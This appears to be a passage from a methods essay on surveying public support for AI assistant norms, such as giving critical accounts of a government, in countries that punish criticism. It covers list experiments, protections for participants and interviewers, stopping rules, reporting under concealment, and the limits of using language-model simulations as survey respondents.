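Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums, and arguably Anthropic's 2023 experiment, at level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by deciding beforehand on its criteria for merging, rewording and rejecting statements.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that more power is not always better, because an organisation that moves up the levels with a poor process may bind itself to a poor decision. They therefore provide a "system card" of questions about 13 qualities of a process, including whether participants are informed and represent the public, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether watchdogs can hold the organisation to its promises.

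The card covers most of the seven conditions but omits two that matter a great deal under nonliberal institutions. It has no questions about whether participants could be punished for their answers or might hide their opinions, or about whether the questions participants answer mean the same thing to people in different countries. An assessor could complete the card without discovering that half the participants had lied out of fear.

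Ovadya and colleagues agree with the objection that democracy also requires human rights and freedom of expression, but reply that other frameworks already assess these in national politics. An assessor could therefore use the card alongside V-Dem's ratings. The ratings would show whether a country is repressive, but not whether a particular survey protected the people who answered it.

Some of the card's questions could encourage dangerous choices. Ovadya and colleagues ask whether the public knows about the process and how to join, and whether outsiders can verify the inputs behind a decision. Good answers to both would build trust in Denmark, but in a country that punishes criticism, publicity alerts the police, and verifiable inputs may identify the people who supplied them. They also ask whether the process draws on powerful stakeholders whose cooperation a decision needs to last, which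 in such a country would include the ministry that bans criticism.

Level 1 is the sensible limit until a process in such a country passes a test of safety. At level 3, the developer would have to adopt a norm that people may have supported only out of fear.

### A study in a country that punishes criticism

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people in a country think an assistant should give a critical account of the government's record when asked. Courts there have jailed people for insulting the president, but private polling is legal. The design below needs 4,800 adults.

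Local lawyers would first confirm that the survey is legal. If it needs a permit and officials would strike out the main question, the developer would not ask that question covertly, because the interviewers would suffer the consequences. About 40 people would then explain the draft questions in their own words, say which answers they think officials want, and suggest what is missing.

Interviewers visit randomly chosen homes, select one adult at random and hand over a tablet that plays the questions through headphones. People who can't read can then take part, and nobody else in the room hears the questions. The interviewer explains who is paying for the study and can't see the answers.

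The tablet records an age band, sex, one of ten large regions, the version of the questionnaire and the answers. It does not record names, phone numbers, voices, exact times or written comments. Supervisors use a list of addresses to check within two days that interviewers made their visits, and then destroy the list. If a region has only one respondent over 70, the team combines her age band with the next one down.

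#### What people read and answer

A random half of the sample reads two accounts of hospitals in an imaginary country, one bland and one critical, with arguments for and against letting an assistant write each. The other half reads a text of the same length about whether assistants should be formal. Because the country is imaginary, nobody has to handle forbidden material, but people learn what the norm means without learning anything about their own government. The study can therefore only partly establish whether they endorse the norm.

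Everyone then answers two lists, one of which includes the critical-account norm. A third list includes a harmless test statement for half the sample, such as "tell users how long a reply will take". A random quarter of the sample, 1,200 people, also answers direct questions about the norm and the test statement. The other 3,600 never have to state an opinion of the norm. Finally, everyone rates a pair of vignettes, which show whether groups use the word "critical" differently.

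With typical variation in the answers, the margin of error is about 4 points for the list estimate and 3 for the direct one. The study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of just under 7 points between the two estimates. Diaz points out in *Assessing the Validity of Prevalence Estimates in Double List Experiments* that using two lists requires the method's assumptions to hold for both. If estimated support is 35 per cent from one list and 60 from the other, something has gone wrong with at least one of them.

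The results might look like this:

| | Read about formality | Read the two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Support when asked directly | 40% | 44% |
| Support by list | 48% | 60% |

The list figures suggest that reading the accounts raised real support by 12 points, more than the 7.5-point margin of error on that difference. A survey with only direct questions would have recorded a rise of 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The measured gap between the two methods also grew from 8 to 16 points, perhaps because people who became more critical also became more guarded. But the margin of error on that 8-point increase is over 9 points, so the developer could not claim to have shown that the gap grew.

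#### People who count carelessly

Researchers need to use the harmless test statement in each country to check whether the length of a list changes how people count. Longer lists seemed to make Russians undercount, but *Placebo statements in list experiments* (Riambau and Ostwald, 2020) found that people with little education in Singapore overcounted on longer lists.

Riambau and Ostwald recommend giving the control group an extra statement that has to be false, so that both groups see lists of equal length. For an AI survey, this might be "give users the wrong date on purpose". Agerberg and Tannenberg (2021), in *Dealing with measurement error in list experiments*, show that this doesn't generally remove bias from careless answers.

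The arithmetic explains why. Suppose careless respondents pick any possible number at random. Their average is 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, so they create a difference of 0.5, as if half of them held the sensitive view. If *w* is the share of careless people and *s* is true support among everyone else,

estimate without the false statement = (1 − *w*) × *s* + *w* × 0.5

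estimate with the false statement = (1 − *w*) × *s*

If 20 per cent of respondents are careless and true support is 20 per cent, the first estimate is 26 per cent and the second is 16 per cent. Agerberg and Tannenberg propose a mixed control list, in which only some of the control group sees the false statement. In this example, showing it to 60 per cent of that group would give an estimate of exactly 20 per cent. But to choose that proportion, a researcher needs a good guess of true support and of the behaviour of careless respondents.

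#### When to stop

The team writes its stopping rule before the first interview. The study ends if any of these things happen:

- An official demands names, answers or a list of staff.
- Police question an interviewer about the study, or a participant about taking part.
- Someone outside the team gets hold of a tablet or an address list.
- The government announces penalties for the kind of opinion the survey collects.

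One credible report that someone has been hurt is enough to stop the study, because waiting for a pattern means letting more people get hurt. A person who lives in the country and has no stake in the results can stop it without anyone else's approval. The team then deletes all answers except those it still needs to protect people, pays its interviewers in full, and doesn't resume just because it is 500 interviews short of its target.

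### Risks to participants and local staff

Truex has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer, but that is little evidence that running surveys is safe. In 2002 Iranian authorities arrested several pollsters after a survey found that roughly three in four respondents favoured talks with the United States. Keeping the respondents anonymous did not hide who had published the figure.

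Local interviewers may face more danger than anyone else in the study. They visit dozens of homes, neighbours remember them, and unlike foreign researchers, they can't leave the country when the project ends. A developer should let them refuse a district or a question without losing pay, keep their names out of publications unless they want the credit, and pay for a lawyer before they need one. Someone who badly needs the job may still accept a risk she would otherwise refuse.

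Informed consent has similar limits. A participant can accept a risk to herself, but the police may also question her brother, who did not consent. She also can't weigh a risk that the researchers can't estimate. A signed consent form records that she took part, so spoken consent is often safer. American rules allow an ethics board to waive the signature when the form would be the only record linking a person to the study and the main risk would be harm from a leak.

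An ethics board at a foreign university may know little about local policing, and a local board may answer to the government. The University of Southern California's board gave the list experiments in China "exempt" status, an American category for research that doesn't need full review. That may have been right, since the survey was online and the lists concealed individual answers. A study that sends interviewers to people's doors needs closer review, with advice from independent local people.

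The developer also has to justify the risk. Participants and staff bear most of it, while the developer gets the data. The developer should not run the study if no possible answer would change how its assistant behaves.

### When the conditions conflict

Strict identity checks keep out fake respondents but may frighten away real ones. The better choice depends on which error is larger. Suppose 60 per cent of people support the norm. Without checks, fake opponents make up 5 per cent of the sample, so recorded support is 57 per cent. With passport checks there are no fakes, but a quarter of supporters and no opponents refuse to take part, so recorded support drops to 53 per cent. The survey without checks is more accurate until fakes make up about 12 per cent of the sample. It is also safer for respondents, so a developer might accept a higher share of fakes than that.

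Openness also conflicts with anonymity. Outsiders can verify a result more easily if they have every individual answer, but a file that lists age, district, language and profession may identify a single doctor in a minority town. The organiser can publish tables for large groups and let a few trusted researchers examine the full data in a secure place. This reduces the risk of exposing someone, but the public then has to trust those researchers' account of the result.

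If participants in every country can rewrite the questions, the organiser can no longer compare answers across countries. The organiser can keep a small set of questions fixed everywhere and let participants rewrite the rest, but the question that people in one country object to most may be a fixed one.

Inclusion and safety are the hardest requirements to reconcile. A persecuted minority may have the strongest interest in whether an assistant will describe the government's record, and its members may face the greatest danger if they take part. Leaving them out biases the result, but sending an interviewer to their village could do them serious harm. Safety should come first, because organisers can't undo an arrest and can still report that the group is missing.

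### Reporting a result when a condition fails

If a survey fails the test of safety, the developer can still publish a range. Suppose 80 per cent of respondents say that an assistant should decline to criticise the government. In the Chinese list experiments, direct questions overstated support for the regime by up to 28.5 points on average. If concealment could inflate support for this restrictive norm by anything from 0 to 28.5 points, then

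lowest plausible support = recorded support − largest plausible inflation = 80 − 28.5 = 51.5 per cent

Under that assumption, true support lies between 51.5 and 80 per cent, so it is a majority. If the survey had recorded 70 per cent, the range would be 41.5 to 70 per cent, and true support might not be a majority. The table also includes the average gap of 14 points that Blair and colleagues found across authoritarian countries.

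| Recorded support | If nobody conceals | If inflation is 14 points | If inflation is 28.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 66% | 51.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 61% | 46.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 56% | 41.5% |

The most important assumption, which nobody has tested, is that a gap measured in answers about support for a regime also applies to answers about how AI should behave. The gap for AI could be smaller if the government has taken no position on chatbots, or larger if it has just run a campaign against foreign assistants.

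The calculation also assumes that concealment can only inflate support, and by at most 28.5 points. That figure comes from one country, and undercounting on lists may have exaggerated it. A harsher government elsewhere might frighten more people into concealing their views.

It also matters whether one carries over a number of points or a share of people. If a fraction *h* of opponents hide their opinion,

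true opposition = recorded opposition / (1 − *h*)

If recorded opposition is 20 per cent, true opposition is 40 per cent if half of opponents hide their view, and 50 per cent if three in five do. In the Chinese experiments, more than four in five opponents hid their view when asked about support for Xi Jinping. The same share in this survey would put true opposition above 100 per cent, which is impossible, so the AI norm in this example can't be as sensitive as that question was. But it could still be sensitive enough to eliminate the majority, so 51.5 per cent is a lower limit on true support only if we accept the 28.5-point cap.

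In a random sample of 2,000 with 80 per cent support, the margin of error is about 1.8 points. This widens the range, lowering its lower end from 51.5 to 49.7 per cent, so a majority is no longer established. The developer would need roughly 2,700 respondents to keep the lower end above 50 per cent.

Refusals can weaken the result more than either. If 10 per cent of the people invited decline and all of them oppose the norm, the lower end drops to about 46 per cent. To show a majority without assuming anything about the people who refuse, the survey would need a response rate of at least 97 per cent, which hardly any survey achieves. A published majority therefore also assumes that the people who declined are not very different from those who answered.

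A developer could report the weaker result this way: "Of those who answered, 70 per cent said that the assistant should decline. Some may have been afraid to disagree. We cannot rule out that fear added more than 20 points, in which case most people hold the opposite view or have none." Readers then know the figure at which the conclusion changes and can judge for themselves how afraid people are.

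Other failures require the developer to describe the results differently. If people lacked competing information, the developer should call the result agreement, not endorsement. If a group is missing, the developer should say so in the headline instead of claiming to describe the whole country. If translations differed, it can report each country's figure separately, without ranking them. If officials removed a question, it should disclose that next to the results, not in an appendix.

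### When no safe study is possible

#### Asking people abroad

A developer could survey people who have left the country. They speak its languages and remember its institutions, and many can talk more freely. But they may be wealthier than the people who stayed, or more opposed to the government. Living abroad also changes what they know. An emigrant who has read a free press for ten years may tell the developer what her former neighbours would think if they were better informed, rather than what they think now.

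Comparing recent arrivals with people who left long ago gives some idea of the size of this effect. If 50 per cent of people who arrived last year support critical accounts and 65 per cent of those who arrived ten years ago do, time abroad may have changed their minds, but the two groups might also have left for different reasons, such as work and war. Emigrants are most useful for testing translations, vignettes and lists before researchers use them with people at home. Even that carries some risk, because a government can threaten emigrants' relatives.

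#### Asking something safer

The developer could also ask about a less sensitive subject, such as whether an assistant should give critical accounts of private companies, foreign governments or the local council. If hardly anyone wants criticism of companies, there is some reason to think that people dislike critical assistants in general. If most people want it, they may still make an exception for the president, out of loyalty or fear of disorder.

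Safer questions also stop being safe if the developer explains how it uses them. Once it announces that it treats answers about companies as a sign of what people think about the government, later respondents have reason to be careful about what they say about companies too.

#### Asking a language model

Researchers can also give a language model an age, sex, education and country and ask it to answer a survey as that person would. This is fast and puts no respondent in danger. Some results are encouraging. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, 2025) compared simulated answers with a random-sample survey in Chile and found accuracy above 90 per cent for questions about trust.

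Models' simulations of survey answers tend to be less accurate where a developer would most need them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models against the World Values Survey in 59 countries. The simulations matched real answers better in richer, better-governed countries and worse in places such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. Over 95 per cent of Iraqis said they trust their family completely, compared with about 60 per cent of Americans, but the most accurate model overall predicted about 40 per cent for both.

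The language of the question also affected the models' answers. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 90 per cent of Jordanians chose security. One model, answering as Jordanians in English, gave freedom a probability of 100 per cent. In Arabic, it gave security 79 per cent. Jian and colleagues see this as a sign that using the local language can improve accuracy, although it did not help every model. On political questions, using the local language could also introduce the pro-government slant that Waight and colleagues found.

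A simulation may not beat much simpler methods. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with a table that gives the most common answer among real people of the same age, sex, education and country. Across 63 countries, the models predicted individuals' answers 11 to 22 percentage points less accurately than the simple comparison methods. Larger models did not solve the problem. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. In the United States, political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent in the simulated answers.

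National averages are easier to predict than individual answers, but even for averages a model may not improve on simpler methods. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports that, in the 30 countries of the European Social Survey, averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries worked better than the simulation. Stronger models have come out since these studies, so accuracy may have improved.

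Better models would not solve the main problem, because researchers check simulations against surveys, and concealment distorts those too. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, describes using Global Dialogues as "ground truth" to test how well models represent particular communities. That is a sensible test if people answered the survey freely, but otherwise a developer has no ground truth and can't tell a good simulation of their real opinions from a bad one. Simulated respondents may help researchers find confusing questions before a study, but their answers should not count as evidence of what a frightened public wants.

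#### Leaving the norm undecided

A developer can also admit that it doesn't know what people in the country want. The assistant still has to respond when a user asks about the government's record, so the developer has to choose a default without claiming public support. It can base the default on other reasons, such as the right to information or the danger that the request could create for the user, and publish them. It should also say what would make it ask the public again, such as a change in the law or a safer way to collect answers. This is better than citing a figure it has no reason to trust, because critics can then dispute the developer's reasons instead of a public opinion that nobody has measured.
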